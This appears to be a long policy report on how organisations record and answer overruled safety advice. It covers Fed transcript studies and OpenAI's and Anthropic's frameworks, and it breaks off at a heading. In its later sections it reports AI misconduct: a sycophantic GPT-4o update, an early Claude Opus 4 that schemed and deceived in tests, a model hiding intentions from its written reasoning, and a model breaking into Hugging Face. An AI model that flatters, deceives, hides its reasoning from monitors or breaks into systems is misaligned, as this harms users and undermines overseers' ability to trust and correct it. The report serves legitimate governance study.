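An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 gives a more useful breakdown. Its categories add up to 89 recommendations: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and 2 with "no further updates". Meta has presumably dropped recommendations that it finished in earlier periods, so the 24% marked complete is not a lifetime completion rate. The label "no further updates" is unhelpful because readers learn that reporting has ended but not whether Meta did the work.

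The Oversight Board checks some of this itself. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board requires Meta to prove that it has implemented a recommendation, and by that standard Meta implemented many more than it turned down in every quarter of 2024. This is better evidence than the 74%, which also counts work that Meta only reports it was already doing.

Meta and the Board also describe their relationship differently. Writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". A few months earlier, Dawn had reported on the Board's review of its first five years under the headline *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Meta still deserves some credit for answering every recommendation in public, which lets outsiders make these comparisons.

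### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence on whether publicity makes people less candid comes from the US Federal Reserve. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, has 7 governors and 12 regional bank presidents when full, and 12 of these 19 members vote at any one meeting. Staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased.

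In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. He had warned that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the committee agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay and later did the same for new ones. Researchers can therefore compare how members spoke before and after they knew their words would be published.

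*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examines whether members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate at meetings from 1989 to 1997. In their summary, Meade and Stasavage report that members were less likely to do so after 1993, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, they ran the same test on formal votes, which the Fed had always published, and found no effect.

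*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives raw counts from the same data. Voting members spoke against the proposal 48 times in the four years before 1993 (about 15% of their statements of opinion) and 27 times in the four years after it (about 8%). But dissenting votes fell even more sharply, from 35 to 13. Since votes were public throughout, something other than the transcripts may have reduced disagreement. Meade and Stasavage's controls deal with part of this problem, but comparing two periods at one committee cannot remove it entirely.

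Swank and colleagues suggest that members moved their arguments to private meetings beforehand, which would reduce disagreement in both speech and votes. The governors work in the same place and could do this easily, while the regional presidents mostly could not. Consistent with this, governors' spoken dissents fell from 17 to 5, and presidents' only from 31 to 22. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, later described a board meeting held the day before as the place for a serious exchange of ideas, though his account does not show that the transcripts caused these meetings. The governors' unity lasted, with regional presidents casting 72 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013 (Calomiris, 2020).

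### Better preparation, less argument

Publicity may also make people prepare more carefully. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tested both effects using software that sorts speech into topics. They separately examined the first part of each meeting, where members present prepared views of the economy, and the second, where members respond to the chairman's proposal.

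The study focused on the 19 members serving in late 1993 and covered four years on each side of the change. Because changes in the economy could also explain differences between the two periods, Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans who had about 20 more years at the Fed. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more.

| Change after 1993, as a share of the earlier average | All members | Newcomers relative to veterans |
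|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned when discussing the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers mentioned when discussing policy | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements about policy | −16% | −34% |
| Questions about policy | −29% | −52% |

Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics when discussing the economy, which suggests that they prepared more. In the policy discussion, they covered a narrower range, spoke less often and were more likely to go along with Greenspan. That last effect was small, about 3.5%, and lost statistical significance when the analysis included more topics. Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded records of dissent also showed no significant difference between newcomers and veterans.

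To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members later took up each speaker's topics. Newcomers' influence within a meeting rose by 2% to 7% relative to veterans', depending on the measure. The researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But these measures track topics of discussion, and members can take up a colleague's topic without making a better decision.

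Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate the quality of members' recommendations directly in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*. They covered 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and counted a member as disagreeing if their preferred interest rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. After the change, disagreement among governors fell from 29% by about 10 percentage points, and disagreement among presidents fell by about 4 points.

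They then modelled how members weigh evidence, policy preferences and reputation. In the model, publicity made recommendations worse in booms and better in recessions, and better overall if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. This was mainly because members set aside their usual preference for high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. If that is right, some of the lost dissent had little value.

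This usefully shows that less dissent doesn't always mean worse decisions, but it depends on the model's assumptions. It also applies poorly to safety, where the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally serious. An organisation might reasonably accept several needless warnings to hear one that prevents a disaster.

### What a delay can and cannot do

The Fed publishes its meeting transcripts after five years, but the prospect of publication still seems to have changed how members behave. Someone who expects to be working in the same field in five years still has a reputation to protect. A delay longer than most careers might restore candour, but the transcript would then appear too late for anyone to use it to correct the decision.

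Delay works better for information that stops being sensitive, such as a company's negotiating position or a software flaw that engineers are about to fix. The organisation can publish after a particular event, such as the end of the negotiation or the release of the fix. A fixed number of years suits records whose main readers will be historians.

The Bank of England chose what to publish partly by the stage of the discussion. As it set out in *BoE announces measures to bolster transparency and accountability*, it began publishing minutes alongside its interest rate decisions in August 2015 and adopted an eight-year delay for transcripts. Its policy meetings then lasted two days. Hansen and colleagues explain that members debated freely on the first day and read prepared statements on the second, and that the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day. They approve because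 publicity can improve a prepared statement but may stifle a debate.

Publishing votes need not discourage dissent if the organisation treats disagreement as normal. Meade (2005) found that Bank of England policymakers dissented in an average of 17% of votes over a period beginning in 1998. Iaryczower and colleagues found that Fed policymakers dissented in 7% of votes between 1970 and 2008, although their spoken recommendations differed from the final decision 22% of the time.

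For safety advice, this evidence favours publishing finished statements and keeping exploratory discussion private. The decision-maker should then rely only on grounds that appear in the written rationale, or the real reasons for the decision will stay private. Similarly, the EPA may not base an air pollution rule on data left out of the public docket.

### Redactions

Some information should stay out of even a finished document. The FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from its refusal letters, and FDA's *Complete Response Letters* explains that the agency's disclosure team assesses each letter separately. Case-by-case judgement makes sense, but the people doing it work for the agency whose decision is under scrutiny. Readers can't tell whether a hidden sentence contains a manufacturing secret or an embarrassing admission.

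The US Freedom of Information Act provides two checks on redaction. Agencies must generally mark where they deleted text, how much they deleted, and which legal exemption they relied on. If a requester sues, a judge can read the full document privately and decide whether the exemption applies. A private organisation can easily copy the first check. The second requires someone outside the decision-maker's control who can read the full text. Anthropic's policy on its published risk assessments now provides for this in some cases.

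That reader should check whether each deletion fits a ground the organisation named in advance, and whether the remaining text gives a false impression of what the advisers recommended or how strongly. The second check matters because cuts that are each justified can together turn a warning into a mild reservation. The overruled adviser should also see the public version before it appears. Advisers are the people most likely to notice a misleading cut, though they may want to disclose too much.

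Organisations should mark edits as well as deletions. After 1993 the Fed began to "lightly edit" its transcripts for readability. Hansen and colleagues point out that this could have removed brief interjections, making the discussions look less lively than they were. The editing was probably harmless to most readers, but it made the effect of publicity on the discussions harder to measure.

Suppose the pump company from the earlier example wants to hide details of its supplier's battery. Its notice could read as follows.

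> We have removed two sentences from page 3 of the safety panel's report because they describe the supplier's circuit design, which is a trade secret. Dr Osei, who chairs the panel, and an outside engineer have read the full report. Both agree that the removal does not change the meaning of recommendation 4. We will review the removal when the new battery goes on sale.

If even the subject of a document is secret, the organisation can still publish how many such documents it holds. The British Treasury does not publish this number for confidential ministerial directions.

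### What to release at each stage

| Item | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The final advice and any vote | When the advisers finish it, before the decision if possible | The public |
| The decision-maker's name and reasons | With the decision | The public |
| Signed dissents | With the decision | The public, without the names of junior staff unless they agree |
| The adviser's reply and the final answer | As soon as each is complete | The public |
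| Progress on promised actions | On dates set in advance | The public, with refusals counted separately |
| Details that are sensitive for a limited time | After a named event, such as a repair | Reviewers first, then the public |
| Transcripts of prepared statements | After a fixed number of years | The public |
| Notes and drafts from open discussion | No routine release | Investigators, if something goes wrong |
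| Trade secrets, personal data and dangerous technical details | No release while the harm remains | Independent reviewers, with a public notice that something is missing |

The first row will meet the most resistance, because publishing advice before a decision puts pressure on the decision-maker. FDA officials already work under this pressure whenever an advisory committee votes in public, and they still overrule some of the votes. Early publication is a mistake if the advice would help someone cause harm, for example by describing a weakness that nobody has fixed. In that case, the organisation should publish a notice that the advice exists, give the full text to its independent reviewers before the decision, and publish that text once it is safe to do so.

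## What AI developers' policies and the law now require

The companies that build the most capable AI models largely write their own rules about safety advice. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both specify who advises on a model and who decides, and give their boards some control. Neither company's policy requires it to send advisers a written answer when it rejects their recommendation. Laws in California and the EU add duties to publish and to justify, but these mostly concern a model's risks and have much less to do with disagreements about it.

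### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews models that might help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Staff give the group a report on what the model can do and, if it needs safeguards, a second report on those safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

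The group isn't very independent. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so the group could issue a recommendation that most of its members oppose. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. Advisers therefore have to consider disruption to the business, which leadership is already well placed to weigh, and a reader cannot tell how much this has softened their advice. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

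Suppose OpenAI's advisory group recommended a delay and the chief executive released the model anyway. OpenAI would have to document the reports the group received and the group's decision and reasoning, so the advice would be fairly well recorded. Employees could ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. For a major release, OpenAI would also publish its reasons for going ahead. But no clause requires leadership to tell the group why it disagreed, or requires the published reasons to mention the group's objection, so an accurate explanation could still leave readers unaware that the chief executive had overruled the group.

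OpenAI's board has more power than most of the overseers described so far. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, whereas the nuclear safety board could only make the Secretary of Energy answer again. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but does not require leadership to report each rejected recommendation, so the committee may have to ask about them.

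In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. Under the framework, the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Few of the written rationales in earlier sections included such conditions. The recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate", which is weaker than a duty to respond to them. The company "may" consult outside experts but does not have to.

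The newer framework also covers smaller disasters. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It states that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, so it could still override a warning.

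OpenAI does have to say so publicly if it relaxes its safeguards because another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It may relax them only after confirming rigorously that this has happened and concluding that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### The unfinished rewrite

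In August 2026 OpenAI promised to change its Preparedness Framework. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two immediate reasons: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the platform during testing, and that most of the framework dated from December 2023.

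In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It also committed to halting development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release under the existing framework.

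OpenAI may have kept the substance of its promise. It had paused some training, isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring before it reached that judgement. But the framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the lower, "High" level. The Safety Advisory Group therefore had no published Critical standard to assess Astra against, and outsiders still have none to check the result against.

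OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still working on a framework to codify its new practices. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company contains, tests and monitors its models. As of early December, the April 2025 version apparently remains in force, including its rules on who may overrule whom.

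There is also some doubt about who prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

One of OpenAI's new monitoring rules handles unresolved doubt better than the framework does. Automated monitors page safety, security and research staff if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, and the staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the framework, however, leadership can go ahead with a release while the Safety Advisory Group is still asking for tests.

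### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing all its public models and some internal ones. Company specialists draft the report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release and development plans.

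They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Including the feedback is a good safeguard because the directors can read staff objections without relying on the chief executive's summary. The weakness is that the board and the Trust normally hear about the decision after it has been made.

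The board and the Trust have a larger role if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Both must then approve the Risk Report. This extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find the argument attractive, and every developer could use it at the same time.

Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of the models justify their risks, and why. It must also discuss notable changes to the safeguards described in the previous report, any failure to meet its published safety goals, and whether certain internal releases made since that report still look reasonable in light of new information. This review resembles the follow-up that was missing from many of the government cases, but the required topics do not include rejected recommendations.

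A Risk Report is also a poor record of any one release, because Anthropic does not write one for each new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy's steps for internal feedback and notification apply only to Risk Reports, although the Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant release decisions.

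### When outsiders must review Anthropic's work

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report meets two conditions at once:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right.

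A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. No review is required for a heavily redacted report on a model below the threshold, or for a complete public report on a model above it. The second exemption makes some sense because outsiders can criticise a complete report themselves, but it leaves nobody responsible for doing so.

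The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Anthropic determines whether a model is highly capable. In July the company clarified that a model does not cross the threshold just because AI is greatly speeding up research, if other sources of progress are slowing enough to keep the overall pace steady. This definition is defensible for a threshold meant to capture runaway acceleration, but it may also delay the first compulsory review.

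Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand a review at any time (Anthropic, 2026). That review may be private. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on its goodwill for their income or reputation.

The reviewers get a nearly complete report. They publish their disagreements with its main claims and recommend ways to reduce risk. They also assess whether the redactions are justified and whether any hide something material to a disagreement. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. These terms are better than those the FDA's advisers have, and they make it hard for Anthropic to present a critical review as favourable.

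The external review is likely to come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

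Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to answer the reviewers in writing. The company expects to spend some time on their follow-up questions, which helps them understand the report but does not tell them what became of their recommendations. Anthropic also commissions a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether it followed its own procedures. That check could confirm that a review took place, but it would not cover whether Anthropic had a good reason for rejecting the reviewers' recommendations.

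### How the company rules compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives advice | The Safety Advisory Group, and outside experts if OpenAI wants them | Staff, usually trusted outsiders, and in some cases formal external reviewers |
| Who may reject it | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with approval from the board and the Trust in marginal-risk cases |
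| Must reasons be in writing? | Yes for accepting the risk, no for rejecting the advice | Yes for accepting the risk, no for rejecting the advice |
| Who hears about it | The board committee can ask, and staff can request a summary | The board and the Trust receive the decision and the internal feedback |
| Must the adviser get an answer? | No | No |
| What the public sees | Test results and reasons for major releases, with redactions | Risk Reports with marked redactions, and any public external review |

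Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after a corporate governance body, rather than an individual, finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This requirement makes it harder for one executive to approve a release without proper scrutiny, but it also makes it less clear who should be recorded as responsible for overruling expert advice.

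### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Act lists topics the framework must cover, such as how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but mostly lets the company decide its own approach to each.

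When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. It does not have to use outside evaluators or publish their recommendations. If it redacts a document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

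A developer must therefore justify changes to its framework, but not decisions made under it. It would have to explain rejecting its advisers' recommendation only if the framework required it to. A developer that wrote such a duty into its framework would be legally bound to follow it until it changed the text.

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

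### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known allegation under SB 53 shows that compliance can depend on how a company words its own policy. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods.

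The Midas Project's reading of the text seems the more natural one, but OpenAI's is not absurd. For models with High cyber capability, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. Long-range autonomy is mentioned in the next column, which describes how such a model could cause harm "in conjunction with" it. A separate table lists a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High capability in a tracked category, but only as a "potential response".

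OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by asking the Safety Advisory Group for a written interpretation before the release and publishing it. Anthropic's policy at least assigns interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, although the officer also takes part in the decisions that depend on those interpretations.

The Midas Project could publish its allegation, but only the state's attorney general can sue OpenAI under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

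The same argument would be harder to make today. Since May, OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the one California requires, which commits the company to "appropriate" mitigations without repeating the disputed requirement. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Keeping a voluntary policy separate from a legal one lets a company promise more than the law requires without fear of being sued if it falls short, but the most specific promises may then be the least enforceable.

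### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. Developers can show that they do so by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign it, and developers that do not sign must show compliance in other ways.

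For overrides, the Code's most useful requirement is the model report that a signatory sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer be. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside input informed the decision. An official who reads that a company consulted outside experts can at least ask what they advised.

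| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Describe how the company uses them, and disclose their part in assessing each new model | Use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Justification | Explain material changes to the framework | Explain why a model's risks are acceptable and how the company decided |
| Records | Keep unredacted documents for five years | Keep detailed documentation for the AI Office |
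| Main reader | The public | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary |

A signatory to the Code may do without independent evaluators if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if a genuine search finds nobody qualified. The Code also gives outsiders a role after a model's release. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a template framework based on the Code, which includes a heading for independent assessors in its section on monitoring released models.

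Developers must also keep their model reports up to date. OpenAI has committed to updating a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for instance by a serious incident. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception is convenient for the company, but it could leave an outdated justification on file for a model that people are still using.

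The AI Act's timetable let the Commission enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a much stronger penalty than California's. But an official who sees the full justification may be unable to tell that the company's own advisers opposed it, and the public may see only a summary.

### What staff can do

Employees are often the first to know that a company has rejected safety advice. Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about possible violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company implements it. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating reports of violations.

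Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously and choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company must document each report and its findings, update the board every quarter and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

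At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full Risk Report, so a reasonable number of people can notice if the public version is misleading. Until July, the company had to share the full report with all staff who held regular clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions, because Anthropic wants to restrict its most sensitive information as the company grows.

Anthropic's reporting channel is for breaches of the policy. An executive who follows every step and then rejects good advice has not breached it, so an employee who objects would have to do so through internal feedback on the Risk Report. That feedback reaches the board and the Trust, but the policy does not guarantee the employee a reply.

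SB 53 comes closest to giving an adviser the right to an answer. Large developers must let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or breaking the Act. The company must then update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. The Act does not give this right to an outside reviewer who raises the same warning.

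## What happened when AI developers received unwelcome advice

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allow them to reject safety advice without answering the adviser, but do not show how the companies treat warnings in practice. Four cases since April 2025 give some idea. Only one comes close to a completed override, and each became public for a different reason.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Some of the experienced testers who talk to new versions before launch said that this one "felt" slightly off. The model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, but the testers did not identify this fault. OpenAI's later account mentions no recommendation to hold the update back.

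The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although the testers' impressions were less favourable. OpenAI launched the update and finished rolling it out on 25 April. Users soon posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised bad ideas and encouraged anger or impulsive behaviour, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update.

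OpenAI has not published the testers' notes or any reasons written before the launch. On 2 May it posted an unusually frank explanation, saying that it had considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions but had wrongly decided to rely on the users' response instead. It did not say who made that decision.

The trial was weak evidence against the testers' unease, because a flattering model will tend to do well when the test is whether people like it. A decision-maker who had to write down why the trial outweighed that unease might have noticed this. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only an impression and the numbers look good.

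OpenAI knew of a warning, understood that it might be a reason to wait, and launched anyway. This was in substance an override, although it does not meet a strict definition because nobody is known to have made a recommendation. A company that collects its testers' impressions but never asks them whether to launch will record very few overrides.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When deception served its goal, the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it inside or outside Anthropic.

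On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released a later version of Claude Opus 4 than the one Apollo had tested. The company attributed most of the deception to the early version's habit of obeying almost any instruction from whoever had set it up, and said further training had largely corrected this. It also argued that many of Apollo's test scenarios were extreme and that many of the model's schemes would have failed in practice.

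On the day it released the model, Anthropic published Apollo's advice and its own reply in the system card, a document describing the model's tests. Readers got the warning and the reply together, as they do with dissents at the European Medicines Agency. The weakest part of the reply is the evidence that the correction worked, because Anthropic relied on its own findings about the final version. A second test by Apollo would have been more convincing.

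Anthropic later let METR, an outside reviewer, talk to Apollo about what Apollo had seen, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also asked about a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model and how Anthropic had dealt with it. Anthropic provided evidence, which remains private. METR concluded that the released model posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage, but by then the model had been public for five months.

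Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about, so if the correction worked, Anthropic did not override the advice. Saying that "Apollo advised against release and Anthropic released it anyway" would be misleading. It is harder to check whether Anthropic followed the advice about internal use, since a developer can run an early version internally without announcing it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments

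METR has published reviews of three risk assessments in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of one kind of catastrophe. METR read unpublished material, asked the company questions and criticised the argument, but it never recommended withdrawing a model.

| | Pilot | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
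| METR's work | 20 August to late October | 11 February to 4 March | 6 March to 27 April |
| Issues METR dropped | More than 11 of 23 | 9 | 2 |
| Did METR accept the risk rating? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but because of other evidence |
| Anthropic's power over publication | A check for confidential information | A general veto, which it did not use | A general veto, which it did not use |

During the pilot, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning its models write before they reply. Such pressure is a concern because a model penalised for writing down a bad intention may keep the intention and learn not to write it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

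METR had limited means of checking what it was told. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they did "not endorse every concern" that METR and an internal review team had raised, although they largely agreed with both. They added that more discussion might have settled some of the disagreements, but they preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. That was reasonable for a trial run, but readers cannot tell from the announcement which concerns were rejected.

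The second review came too late to affect a release. Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, when the model was already public, and METR officially began work the next day. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes more than two dozen requests for information and a revised report three weeks later. METR then published two reviews, one of each version, and listed every issue it had dropped. Few of the public bodies in earlier sections show the effect of advice so clearly.

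METR dropped or downgraded several issues after Anthropic gave it private explanations, which the public report did not always include. Where an explanation is missing, readers know that METR was satisfied but not why.

A reply from Anthropic would have done much to clarify one unresolved issue. In 2025 the company's argument relied partly on the assumption that Claude was not used at scale by other major AI developers, whose safeguards might be weaker. METR wanted the new report to state the same assumption, but Anthropic's revised version still did not. A possible reason is that Anthropic expected some rival developers to use Opus 4.6, as it said in its *Risk Report* (2026), published that February. If that was the reason, Anthropic was right not to state an assumption it no longer believed, but its argument then needed something to replace it.

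### The survey of 16 employees

METR's third review covered the section of the February Risk Report on the danger that AI could automate research and advance science and technology faster than society could cope with. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to doing research without people, but its usual tests were no longer enough to settle the matter. On one test, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out the abilities of an entry-level researcher. Much of the argument therefore depended on a survey of 16 employees.

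Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people surveyed believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this.

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same.
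- Five employees had at first given higher answers. Anthropic went back to those five and not to the others, which could have nudged the total downwards, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate.

METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the claim, because its own tests suggested the same and nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. Both judgements can be right, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion, but a company could easily quote only METR's agreement.

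As with the sabotage report, METR wrote one review of the section as it stood and another that allowed for the corrections it expected. METR (2026) told readers to rely on the first. This was wise, because in the second METR gave Anthropic credit for changes the company had not yet published.

| METR's point | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Pilot: check how much pressure training put on written reasoning | Investigated and revised the report |
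| Pilot: avoid unnecessary pressure of that kind | Proposed steps for future models, and reported changes to its training |
| Pilot: summarise redacted comparisons between models | Disclosed that it had given METR the details, and kept them private |
| Opus 4.6: state which abilities sabotage would require | Revised the report, and METR dropped the issue |
| Opus 4.6: state the assumption about other developers | Left it out of the revised version |
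| Automated research: correct the survey result | METR expected a correction |
| Automated research: offer lower probabilities and survey more people | METR's review records no answer |

The Risk Report in the last row appeared on 24 February, one day before METR sent Anthropic its draft criticisms of the same survey in the sabotage report. The company had no chance to act on them, so the row is not evidence of a refusal. Its later reports are a better test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the company's August report discusses exposing its models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which suggests that the problem of training pressure had not gone away.

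None of the three reviews led Anthropic to overrule advice about a release. METR accepted each risk rating, and Anthropic acted on many of its criticisms. Anthropic might have faced a harder choice if METR had reviewed the model before release. On the February evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. It was reassured partly by the model's uneventful public record, which a reviewer working before release would not have had. Such a reviewer could have run its own tests and asked for more information, but it might also have advised Anthropic to wait.

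Anthropic's veto also limits what these reviews prove. The company requested no redactions in the third review, and METR reworded one minor point in the second to reveal less about training. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so its absence would have been noticeable if Anthropic had vetoed it. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove sensitive information but not block a whole review.

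The scope of the review also mattered. METR did not examine the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports Anthropic's August disclosure that the filters meant to block help with such weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people could use those platforms. METR might not have found this gap, but nobody had asked it to look there. As of the August report, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review.

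### OpenAI's adult mode

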